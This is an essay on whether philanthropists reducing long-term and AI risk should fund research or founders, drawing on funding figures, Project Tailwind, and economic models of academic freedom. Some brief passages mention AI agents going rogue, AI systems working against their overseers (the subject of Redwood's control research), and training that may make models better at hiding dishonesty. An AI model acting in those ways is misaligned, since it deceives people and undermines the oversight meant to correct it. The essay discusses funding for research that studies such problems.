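# Funding research or funding founders to reduce long-term risk

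## What funders are choosing between

Long-term risk is the risk of events that could kill or permanently set back humanity. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Donors who want to lower this risk can pay people to study the dangers and possible defences, or pay founders to put a defence into use. Founders are people who start an organisation and are responsible for its survival. Most large donors fund some of both but disagree about the proportion.

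Private donors matter because everyone else has weak reasons to pay. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they paid. A company that made a pandemic less likely could not charge everyone it protected. A government can tax the people it protects, but only within its own borders. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if an American programme protected everybody equally, American taxpayers would bear the whole cost for roughly 4% of the benefit. Future generations have the most to lose, but they cannot vote or pay for protection today.

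Alexander Berger made a similar argument about a malaria vaccine in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public discussion with the political theorist Rob Reich in July 2026. He said the people who need the vaccine do not vote in American elections and are too poor to influence drug companies. In an interview summarised in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, he also called guardrails for AI a natural job for philanthropy, because governments move more slowly and nobody should want AI companies to regulate themselves. Berger has an interest in this conclusion because he runs Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest funder of AI safety.

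Governments fund some work on long-term risk, though too little. The American research agencies DARPA and NSF, for instance, offer university teams awards of about $1.5m for work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Reich replied to Berger that governments have far more money than donors, and that a successful project must usually pass to a government or a market to reach everyone. On that view, a donor pays for an early trial of a project that others will have to take over.

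### Activity and institution

Choosing between research and founders involves two separate choices, one about the activity and one about the institution. The activity can be finding something out or putting something into practice. The institution can be a university, a research nonprofit, an individual, a new nonprofit or a company. Academic research is research that university staff or students do under university rules on hiring, money and publication. Independent research is done outside universities and companies, by research nonprofits or by individuals on grants. An entrepreneurial project is a new organisation or product, nonprofit or for-profit, that aims to change something in the world directly.

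Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of who pays for AI safety, includes examples of most of the combinations. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focuses on academic research and gave about $10m to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. ILIAD, a funder of theoretical work, supports individual researchers outside the usual academic paths. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their overseers. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, has put up $5m for a single activity, safety research, and will take applications from four kinds of institution: universities, nonprofits, small start-ups and public benefit corporations (for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit).

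Practical work varies as much. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that began in 2022, trains people for careers in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, pays individual creators to make videos and other media about AI risk. Manifold Markets, a company whose website lets people bet on forecasts, is to receive $275,000 from a group of safety funders. Practical work suits universities least, though they do some. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, announced $125m for open scientific datasets, and the recipients included universities as well as nonprofits. That programme is meant to help cure disease, not to reduce long-term risk. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) makes the public-goods case for it, that no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for such data.

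One refused offer shows how separate the two choices can be. EleutherAI is a nonprofit laboratory that builds open-source AI models. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, a venture capitalist offered to raise $100m for it, over 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its nonprofit status, and its head declined. The condition applied to the lab's legal status, so the researchers could have kept building the same models, although investors would presumably have wanted a say before long.

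A research laboratory can also be a start-up. Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside AI models during training, began in August 2023 with $143,000 from four regrantors, who make grants at their own discretion from budgets a funder gives them. The group grew and then merged into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation with a $160m grant from Coefficient. Manifund, which ran the regranting programme, tells this story in a fundraising appeal, so it had reason to pick its best case. The $143,000 paid for both research and founders, because the group needed people to hire, raise money and keep it running as well as a scientific idea. A donor who treats such a grant only as research will overlook the risk that the organisation fails for reasons unrelated to the science.

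### Hits and counterfactuals

Both sides of the argument use two ideas about how to value a grant. The first is hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few will do enough good to justify the cost of them all. If ten grants cost $1m each, and nine achieve nothing but the tenth does $30m worth of good, the donor has done good worth three times what they spent.

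A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a laboratory hires ten researchers with a grant but would have hired eight anyway, the grant's impact is two additional researchers.

In the same appeal, Manifund argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the worth of a whole programme. That is true only if someone adds up the cost of all the misses and asks whether the hits would have found money elsewhere. The size of a hit also needs careful judgement, since Resolution's $160m measures another funder's confidence in the team, and any reduction in risk is still to come.

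The more donors fund the same recipient, the harder it is to judge what difference each one makes. FAR.AI, a research organisation outside the universities, announced commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one of them had not contributed, the others might have filled the gap or taken the absence as a warning, and people outside those conversations can't tell which.

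### Money given and money expected

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations) rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025. Coefficient expects to pass $1bn in 2026, and it committed $352m in August alone. It says staff time is its main limit. The table compares these figures with those Manifund has collected for the other large funders. Manifund competes for some of the same money, but it marks its guesses in footnotes.

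| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | $168m | $351m | over $1bn | Commitments it expects by year end |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m | Commitments up to September |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41m | $35m | $64m | Main grant round, all causes, mostly AI |
| Longview Philanthropy | under half of 2025 | over $60m | $200m | A target from a hiring page since taken down |
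| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | no figure | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI safety | no figure | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |

The rows add up to about $520m for 2025 and $1.7bn for 2026. More than a quarter of the 2026 sum comes from a withdrawn target or an outsider's estimate. By 1 November, Schmidt Sciences had named no winners from its three 2026 calls for AI safety proposals. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130m of grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had published no list of them by November.

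The funders in these rows also overlap. Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, is providing $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing the other $34m. Longview mostly advises rich donors and moves their money, so some of its total may appear in someone else's accounts.

Even the firmest figures need care. Commitments are promises, often spread over several years. Coefficient's grantmakers, for example, have recommended more than $70m for Redwood over two years and $68m over three for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Coefficient's totals are also not quite consistent. TNW reports that Berger expects to give $2bn in 2026 across all causes, including $1bn for global health charities. That leaves $1bn for everything else, which is too little for over $1bn of AI grants plus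 $150m for biosecurity. Perhaps one figure is for promises and the other for payments. For 2025, Manifund's total from Coefficient's public database is $409m, not $351m, because it covers two funds whose remits do not match the categories in Coefficient's own post.

Funders choosing between research and founders would benefit from knowing how much of this money goes to universities, to research nonprofits, and to new organisations and companies, but nobody seems to have published that breakdown. Trace, a database of about $3.5bn in AI safety funding, comes closest, but it sorts grants by cause. Manifund, which built Trace, warns that AI software assigned most of the cause labels and that some of the funders' totals are guesses.

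Three research organisations outside universities (Resolution, Redwood and Epoch) account for nearly $300m of the grants that Coefficient chose to describe in its post. A post about ambition will naturally feature the largest grants, so these are not a representative sample. But they are consistent with a shift away from universities, since the Chronicle of Philanthropy describes an earlier period in which donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI research, largely at universities.

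### The wave that may be coming

Much of the present urgency comes from money that nobody has given yet. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026), who works at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of AI wealth at May 2026 valuations. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI was worth about $220bn. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which she put at about $90bn, and she assumed another $60bn for the charitable accounts of Anthropic's employees. Spending 10% of this $370bn each year would come to $37bn a year, or about $100bn if valuations doubled and the spending rate rose to 15%. She called this napkin maths and noted that the companies could do badly, their stock-market listings could be delayed, or the donors could turn cautious.

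Critics have mostly disputed the 10% figure. In the Asterisk discussion, Reich said the wealthy usually give 1% to 1.5% of their assets a year. He also worried about donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Berger answered that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that industry figures reach 15% or 20%, but pointed out that nobody publishes payout rates for individual funds, so a few that pay out quickly could raise the average while many sit idle. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) uses a base rate of 1.2% and cites a journalist who could find only two major billionaires, MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who have consistently given away 10% or more a year. At 1.2%, Ransohoff's $370bn would produce about $4.4bn in giving a year.

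Valuations matter less than giving rates. By November, investors had valued OpenAI at $1.25tn, after it postponed its listing, and were discussing $1.2tn to $1.3tn for Anthropic, down from an earlier $1.5tn, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026). Using those valuations in Ransohoff's sum, with ownership shares unchanged, raises the total from $370bn to roughly $540bn. That is an increase of less than half, while the dispute over giving rates makes an eightfold difference.

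The OpenAI Foundation's record so far supports both camps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it held about $167bn in OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41m that year. That is around 0.02%, though the Foundation took its present form only in October 2025. Its giving has since sped up. By early December 2026 it had approved $1bn in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the New York Times. Much of this giving has nothing to do with long-term risk. Besides the health datasets, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50m for 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and newsrooms.

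So only a fraction of any wave would reach the causes at issue here. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) estimates that AI safety would receive $6.8bn a year from 2028, of which the field could at first use about $0.9bn well. The model is explicitly a scenario, and its starting point looks too low. It puts the field's total for 2025 at $220m, but Coefficient alone reported $351m. Its figure for 2027 is $410m, less than half of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. A narrower definition of AI safety might explain part of the gap.

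TNW also points out that the money to examine AI companies would come from shares in those same companies, so a fall in their value would shrink the budget for examining them. Coefficient is preparing for the wave of new donations anyway, reasoning that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar now is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. If the new donors give at 1.2%, some of the organisations that grew on that advice will have staff whose salaries no one has promised to fund.

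## The case for funding research first

People who would fund research first begin by pointing out that if an organisation hires in expectation of donations that never come, it may have to close, but others can still use whatever its researchers had published by then. A good measurement can be expensive to make the first time, but it costs almost nothing to copy, and any number of people can use it at once.

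These same qualities make research unattractive to companies. The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, gave the standard explanation. Basic research is work on how something behaves, with no particular product in view. A company that pays for it can't charge everyone who later benefits, because rivals learn from the results and patents protect only some of those results. Companies therefore do less basic research than would be best for everyone, and governments or donors have to pay for the rest. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson later maintained that nobody can predict which inventions a basic result will help, that the range is often large, and that the results should be free for anyone to use. He conceded that he had been partly wrong about patents, since some people had patented basic results.

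Companies pay for some basic research. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, cite a survey in which private firms did more than 22% of it in the United States between 1993 and 1997. They also point out that a shortage of private money is a reason to subsidize research, but the subsidy could go to a company as easily as to a university.

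Protection from a catastrophe is also a public good, so Nelson and Arrow's argument applies to founders as much as to researchers. To put research first, a donor therefore needs some reason to think that people don't yet know what to do.

### Findings that reverse a plan

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described how a sensible plan can go badly wrong when its basis is mistaken. He imagined a hiker who works out how much water to carry and exactly which way to walk, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the careful adjustments worthless. Bostrom calls such a discovery a crucial consideration, meaning one that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, rather than only adjust it as an ordinary consideration would.

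His longest example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. Each consideration he raises reverses the advice of the one before. Nanotechnology could bring clean energy and better medicine, which is a reason to fund it, but terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction. Someone will develop it anyway, though, so responsible people should get there first. If they are already ahead, more money only shortens the time left to prepare. But nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, so starting now would allow the most preparation. However, advanced AI might remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not remove the danger from AI, so it would be better if AI came first and nanotechnology got no extra money. Finally, open opposition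 would make enemies of the scientists in the field, so a small group may do more good by befriending them and pressing for safeguards.

Bostrom thinks such reversals are more common for people who try to improve the very long-term future than for people who want a healthy family and a good career. Billions of people have pursued ordinary goals and learned from the results, while nobody has had feedback on what helps over millions of years.

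Funding research first is most useful when a donor is unsure whether a project would reduce risk or increase it. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering some risk by one unit and a 40% chance of raising it by one unit. Funding it now has an expected gain of 0.2 units. If a study could establish for certain whether the project would help, the donor would fund it only if it would, and the expected gain would rise to 0.6 units. A study that was right 80% of the time would still double the gain, to 0.4. But if the project had a 95% chance of helping, even a perfect study would raise the gain only from 0.9 to 0.95. Hardly anyone thinks that stockpiling protective masks makes a pandemic more likely, for example, so delaying a stockpile to study that question would achieve little.

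This argument supports research on plans that could plausibly do harm, which is a narrower category than research on long-term risk. Such research doesn't require much money. None of Bostrom's steps on nanotechnology needed a laboratory, and a few people paid to think for some months could have produced all of them. Questions that need experiments cost more to answer, such as whether a method for training AI systems makes them more honest or only better at hiding dishonesty.

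### People, credibility and time

Research grants to universities also pay for things that outlast the project. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, listed several for AI. Organisations devoted to AI safety were short of senior people who could guide beginners, while universities had plenty. An ordinary academic may teach hundreds of students over a career, has opportunities to influence policy, and can apply for government money on a scale that few donors could match. *The role of academia in AI Safety* also argues that researchers should publish because it gives them the close feedback they need. Leech acknowledged that paperwork offsets some of these advantages.

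However, a supervisor's seniority in a neighbouring field may not help much. Buck, a commenter on Leech's post, thought that most people doing safety research in universities had supervisors without good ideas about the long-term problem. A student with such a supervisor would still learn how to run an experiment and write it up, but would have to look elsewhere for guidance on what to study.

Universities can also lend credibility. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety researchers built their own training programmes, funders and online forums because journals and conferences were too slow for them. They thereby gave up some of the public trust that scientists earn through peer review and formal credentials. The article cites a Pew survey in which the great majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest. Its criticism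 of AI safety's small circle of donors goes against Transformer's financial interest, since that circle includes its main funder, Coefficient Giving. But general trust in scientists is weak evidence that a minister will listen to a professor of computer science before a well-informed nonprofit.

Neural networks are a better example for the argument about time. University researchers built the first artificial neural networks and formalised backpropagation, the method these networks use to learn from their errors, long before anyone could sell the results. A donor making two-year grants would probably have stopped funding this work. The example is awkward for donors who worry about AI, because those decades of research led to the technology they now want to make safe.

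### When researchers should choose their own work

Aghion and colleagues asked when in an idea's development researchers should stop choosing their own work and take direction from someone else. Their answer is the most precise argument for doing academic research early in that process.

In their model, an idea becomes a product, worth *V*, only if it succeeds at every one of a series of stages. At each stage a researcher can take a practical path, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative path, which does not advance the idea but may be more interesting. Until researchers have seen the idea up close, neither they nor their employers know which path they will prefer. They will prefer the practical path with probability α.

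A university pays the basic wage *R* and lets researchers choose, so it gets practical work only a fraction α of the time. A company makes everyone take the practical path. Researchers forced off the path they prefer suffer a cost *z*, and since this will happen with probability 1 − α, they ask for an extra (1 − α)*z* in wages before they join. With one researcher at the last stage, the expected payoffs are:

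- free researcher: α*pV* − *R*
- directed researcher: *pV* − *R* − (1 − α)*z*

Directing researchers toward practical work adds (1 − α)*pV* to the expected value and (1 − α)*z* to the wage bill, where α is the share of their time that would have gone to practical work anyway. Direction is therefore better whenever *pV* is greater than *z*, for any α below 1. If α is low, direction changes more of what researchers do, but the extra pay they demand for accepting it rises in the same proportion.

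Suppose *V* = 100, *p* = 0.5, α = 0.6, *R* = 5 and *z* = 25. The extra wage for direction is then 0.4 × 25 = 10. Working backwards from the last stage, the best payoff available at each stage becomes the value of completing the stage before it.

| Stage | Value of completing it | Free researcher | Directed researcher | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 25 | 35 | Direction |
| One before | 35 | 5.5 | 2.5 | Freedom |
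| Two before | 5.5 | −3.4 | −12.3 | Neither |

At the last stage, directing researchers adds 20 in expected value and costs 10 in wages. One stage earlier, it costs the same but adds only 7, because so much could still go wrong afterwards. An idea becomes more valuable with every stage it survives, so once directing researchers is the better choice, it stays better until the end. Aghion and colleagues prove that this holds even if some stages are much harder than others. A very hard stage ahead reduces the value of reaching it, so it can't be right to direct researchers up to that stage and then stop directing them.

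The bottom row of the table is less encouraging for advocates of research, because two stages from the end, even the researcher with academic freedom costs more than the work is worth. Aghion and colleagues often avoid this result by setting academic pay at zero, which makes every line of academic research worth starting, however long. They suggest interpreting this to mean that some research will get funded whatever its prospects, which a donor spending real money can't assume.

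The zero wage also affects their most striking example. They consider an idea with eight stages and allow any number of researchers to work on each. If the first three stages happen in academia and the last five in a company, the idea has a 7.8% chance of succeeding. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because researchers are expensive and the company hires only about two for the second stage. Academia would have done that stage better partly because the zero wage let it hire an unlimited number of researchers.

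The case for freedom is stronger in a second version of the model, where the alternative path sometimes leads to a new idea that starts several further lines of research. Suppose that in the table's last stage this path had a 10% chance of starting three lines worth 100 each, which would add an expected 30 to its value. Direction would then have to beat 25 + 30 = 55, but *pV* is only 50, so researchers should stay free even at the end. Aghion and colleagues predict that an idea owned by a company will develop along narrower lines than one left in academia. They cite research that followed 49 venture-backed companies from their first business plans to three years after their stock-market listings and found that only one had changed its main business. They admit that this is hardly a sharp test. The sample also includes only companies that reached a listing, which are the ones whose original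 plans worked.

The model depends on researchers accepting less money for more freedom, and there is direct evidence that they do. According to Aghion and colleagues, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and found that pay was about 20% to 30% lower where they could pursue or publish their own research. Such data leave out people who would refuse a company job at almost any salary, and the gap may be wider for them. The gap also looks much larger in AI, where Transformer reports that an average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But that figure compares students with experienced engineers, and much of the difference must come from companies bidding against each other for talent.

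### When nobody will buy the result

In the model, a company takes over the last stages because it can sell the product. The entrepreneur cares only about money and would pay nothing for an idea that earned none. Most defences against global catastrophe have no paying customer, so *V*, the product's value to the company, would be close to zero and the company would not develop the idea.

Early research loses most of its value unless someone else pays for the later stages. In the table, completing the earlier stage is worth 35 only because there is a buyer at the end. A donor who funds research first therefore has to expect a government or another donor to pay for the last stages, because otherwise nobody will act on the research, even if it is good.

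Donors can also fund directed research themselves, since a research nonprofit can have a director who decides what everyone works on, just as a company does. Aghion and colleagues suspect that universities can promise freedom because they are nonprofits, whose administrators earn nothing extra by supervising scientists closely. That explanation doesn't fit a nonprofit whose founder cares intensely about the outcome. Its staff may care too. If so, being told what to do will bother them less, so the cost *z* falls and it makes sense to start directing them earlier.

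Higher stakes also favor directing research, which advocates of free research may not expect. If *V* in the example rises from 100 to 1,000, direction becomes the better choice in the last four stages. Leaving researchers free is better only in the fifth stage from the end, and before that neither is worth funding. Believing that preventing a catastrophe is worth trillions is therefore not enough to justify leaving researchers to their own interests, unless one also believes that the end is many uncertain steps away.

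Supporters of funding research first have a better reply, which is that a director may not know which path is practical. In the basic model, the director always knows. Aghion and colleagues relax this in a later version, where the director must spend effort to find out and leaves researchers alone if the effort fails. The closer an idea is to paying off, the more effort is worthwhile and the more controlling the company becomes. For the problems Bostrom had in mind, nobody may be able to identify the practical path with reasonable effort, in which case paying researchers extra to follow orders would be a waste.

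A donor can also take a middle course between leaving academics alone and hiring them away, by offering a modest reward for practical work. Aghion and colleagues show that such a reward can be worth its cost in a university, because it sways only the researchers who slightly prefer other work. Stronger rewards aren't worth it, since paying a researcher to choose work they strongly dislike costs more than directing them to do it. A grant programme restricted to AI safety, like the one Schmidt Sciences runs, is roughly a modest reward of this kind. It will attract academics whose interests were already close to the subject, and some will probably relabel work they would have done anyway.

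### How much universities already do

The value of another research grant also depends on how much work is going on without it. In 2020 Leech tried to estimate this for AI safety. Many donors believed that only about a hundred people worked on the problem. Leech, who declared being a PhD student as a conflict of interest, argued that these donors were overlooking academics whose ordinary work helped with safety even though nobody called it that.

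He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find the useful share of their work, he added the part aimed at making today's systems safe to the part that made systems both more capable and safer. He multiplied the total by the fraction of present-day safety work that would carry over to far more advanced AI, then cut the result by 80%, assuming that work in a neighbouring area is worth a fifth as much as work aimed directly at the problem. He concluded that academia's contribution was probably at least of the same order of magnitude as that of the dedicated researchers, but warned against trusting the model's average outputs.

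The conclusion follows almost entirely from the size of academia. Leech cited a review that covered about 110 dedicated researchers in 2019. With 84,000 academics and their work discounted by 80%, academia would match those researchers if only about 0.65% of its AI work were relevant. One commenter thought that working on a topic without knowing why it mattered might make the work 10% less useful, or 98% less. With a 98% discount, the relevant share would have to be about 6.5%.

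Buck made the most damaging objection. To check the model, Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behaviour. He had then named two results from dedicated researchers in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Buck said this did not fit with the two groups being equally productive, and guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work when weighted by value. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he had happened to come across. Another commenter observed that most causes get indirect help from neighbouring fields, so the estimate should change how donors rank AI safety only if AI safety gets more of this help than other causes. Leech later commented that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound." That seems fair, although donors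 can't use the argument to decide how much to give without better numbers.

Academic interest has grown since. A Georgetown University study, reported in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*, found that safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2% of AI research. At the three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though one of the 2026 conferences has yet to be held. An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the exact share depends on what it counted as a safety paper. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with only about 150 of 954 in 2026. People outside the dedicated safety community now publish more safety papers than people in it, as Leech thought they might, but nobody has shown that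 their work is more useful overall.

*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* pointed out that academic-style safety research will become less neglected as more academics take up safety, which matters to anyone choosing what to work on. A donor who pays for one more paper on a fashionable subject may be paying for work that would have appeared anyway. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at those conferences since 2019. Only nine are about AI control, the subject Redwood studies, and three are about biological risks. Much of the work on control and biological risks appears in reports and blog posts instead, but a donor who wants to pay for research that universities aren't already doing could reasonably start with those two subjects.

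### When to stop studying

Researchers can nearly always think of another study worth doing, and they would usually be the ones paid to do it. A donor who insists on understanding a problem first may never get round to acting on it. This objection matters most to people who expect transformative AI soon. Speaking to the publication Transformer, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, described their attitude as "We can't be standing around writing."

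A donor can weigh the value lost by delaying a project against the value of studying it first. In the earlier example, where the chance of a good outcome was 60%, a perfect study tripled the expected gain, so it would be worth waiting for unless the delay destroyed more than two-thirds of the project's value. For the study that is right 80% of the time, the limit is half.

The same example shows that further research can stop being worth the money. If the 80% study is favourable, the chance that the project helps rises from 60% to about 86%. An unfavourable second study of the same quality would cancel out the first and return the donor to 60%, where funding the project was already the better bet. The donor has no reason to pay for a second study, since they would fund the project whatever it found. If the first study had been unfavourable, a second could change the decision and might be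 worth the money.

This works only if the donor has some idea of how reliable the studies are. Bostrom's nanotechnology example is troubling because each argument seems convincing until the next one appears, and he saw no reason to think that the seventh was the last. He compared the problem to chess, where players can't follow every line to the end of the game. Good players look some moves ahead, then judge the position by rough signs such as how many pieces each side has left. For decisions about the long-term future, he proposed a similarly rough rule of preferring whatever makes an acceptable outcome for humanity more likely.

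Donors could set a firmer stopping point for research by deciding, before they pay for a study, which results would lead them to fund the project and which would lead them to drop it. If they can't think of a result that would change their minds, they should spend the money on the project.

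## The case for funding founders of practical projects

Donors often want to fund a project that nobody has offered to run. People who would prioritise funding founders argue that many useful activities have nobody doing them, and that funders receive few good applications from people who want to start projects. A founder can therefore create work that would not otherwise exist, while someone who takes a job at an existing organisation mostly replaces the next-best candidate.

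### Work that nobody is doing

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, described the shortage in December 2025. Coefficient had funded dozens of AI safety projects over ten years, he wrote, yet perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project behind them. His examples included:

- policy advice and advocacy in important countries that funders have neglected
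- better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave
- security software that would let a company develop and run its models inside protected hardware, or would catch someone copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its network
- tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use
- better ways for companies and countries to calm a crisis
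- a stronger system for tracking and reporting AI incidents
- technology to check whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty

Most of these projects need engineers, advocates or diplomats more than they need another study. The treaty technology may need research first, since its builders would have to learn which kinds of cheating it could detect.

Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* (2026) compares AI with older industries that can cause serious harm. Aviation has bodies that certify aircraft and investigate accidents, medicine has disease surveillance and regulators for drug trials, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. Until recently AI had nothing similar. The comparison is a good guide to what AI lacks, but many of those bodies depend on legal powers that a donor can't buy. An air accident investigator can demand the flight recorder, whereas AI companies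 could refuse to let in staff from an incident investigator that a founder had set up with a grant. A government would eventually need to adopt such a project, as Reich said of donors' projects in general.

Muehlhauser blamed the gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications. Coefficient sometimes responds with what he called active grantmaking, in which its staff work out what organisation should exist, look for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and reshape the plan around their own strengths. He thought this had gone very well, but it took much more staff time than judging applications. He wrote this in an advertisement for recruiters who would help find founders, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

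Other Coefficient advertisements describe different shortages. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few advisers can find and vet projects for them. It says a new grantmaker is expected to move more than $30m in the first year. The Tailwind page, which is recruiting founders, calls top talent the bottleneck. Each advertisement describes a shortage in the role it is recruiting for. They could all be right, since founders need someone to approve their grants and grantmakers need someone to fund, but a donor would learn more from knowing how many applications Coefficient receives and what share it considers good enough.

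A lack of applications may also mean that people who know an activity well think it won't work or don't trust funders to keep paying for it.

### A founder compared with a hire

Suppose a research group hires someone who does 10 units of useful work a year, when the next-best candidate would have done 8. The hire adds 2 units. Now suppose that six people, each adding 2 units in a job like that, leave to start an organisation. It has a one-in-three chance of succeeding, and would do 60 units of work a year if it did. Its expected output is 20 units a year and their old employers lose 12, so the new organisation adds 8. This doesn't account for what else the grant could have funded.

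That gain could easily disappear. If there was a 40% chance that somebody else would have started the same organisation, the expected output that the founders can take credit for falls from 20 to 12, which only equals their old employers' losses. If good staff are hard to replace, and the old employer loses 4 units instead of 2 with each departure, the total loss is 24 and the field ends up worse off.

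Staff seem hard to replace in AI safety. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its grantees are hiring across the field. If so, someone who takes a job in the field adds more than the argument for founders assumes, and a new organisation that hires from other AI safety organisations harms them somewhat. Founders who bring in people from outside the field avoid most of this harm. Coefficient hopes to find many of its founders among the staff of the leading AI companies, which avoids the harm only if those people weren't already doing useful safety work there.

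### Kidd's argument from growth

The best-known statement of the case is Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). Kidd runs MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors, so organisations like his would gain money and status from his argument. He declared this conflict of interest, said he had written the essay with ChatGPT, and warned that he had less support for its claims than he would have liked.

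Kidd's main argument was that hiring people one at a time would expand the field too slowly, so it needed founders and training programmes that could each bring in many others. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. The number of working researchers was growing by only 25% a year, although applications to MATS from prospective mentors were growing by 50% a year and those from prospective trainees faster still. At 25% a year, the field would become about six times larger. Tenfold growth would take 33% a year and hundredfold growth 78%. His argument is convincing for the hundredfold target, but the tenfold target needs only slightly faster growth than the field already has, and existing organisations might manage it by expanding.

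Kidd also suggested why founders were scarce. In his view, the people most alert to the risk of an AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, unlike people who start companies. Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or through the rationalist community, which values clear reasoning. Both admired original research more than the ability to organise people, so researchers had higher status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers. Funders had also held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately, which Kidd thought made people doubt that an ambitious project would get support.

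He expected some readers to reply that great founders succeed without help, so a grant to one would make little difference. He pointed to Y Combinator, which gives start-ups money and advice in their first months and has produced some great companies, though those companies might have done well anyway. His own experience is better evidence. At a workshop in the winter of 2021–22 he made contacts that helped MATS to grow, and he thinks he would have found it hard to make them otherwise. But his experience is evidence for holding more workshops, which cost far less than funding an organisation.

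One of Kidd's proposed remedies was for large funders to issue calls specifically for new organisations, with examples of the projects they wanted. Coefficient issued such a call ten months later.

### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind in September 2026. *Open Thread 451*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a call for charities and start-ups working on technical AI safety or the infrastructure around it. Coefficient's *Build something important* introduces a list of initiatives, each of which a grantmaker would like to fund. Applicants can propose their own ideas instead, and Coefficient warns that others may already be working on the listed ones.

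Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three sizes of grant.

| Stage | Amount | Period | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | 9 to 18 months | Developing an idea, testing it and building a team |
| Seed | $2m to $20m | 18 to 36 months | Launching and expanding an organisation |
| Scale | $20m to $200m or more | Not fixed | A new organisation with an exceptional team, or growth for one with a strong record |

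People can apply for pre-seed money before they have set up a legal entity, and if the work goes well they can ask for seed money within three months. Most of the spending would come at the later stages. If Coefficient made twenty pre-seed grants of $1m and followed four of them with seed grants of $10m, the seed grants would cost twice as much in total as the pre-seed grants. So how well it judged what founders did with their first grant would matter more than how well it judged their pitches.

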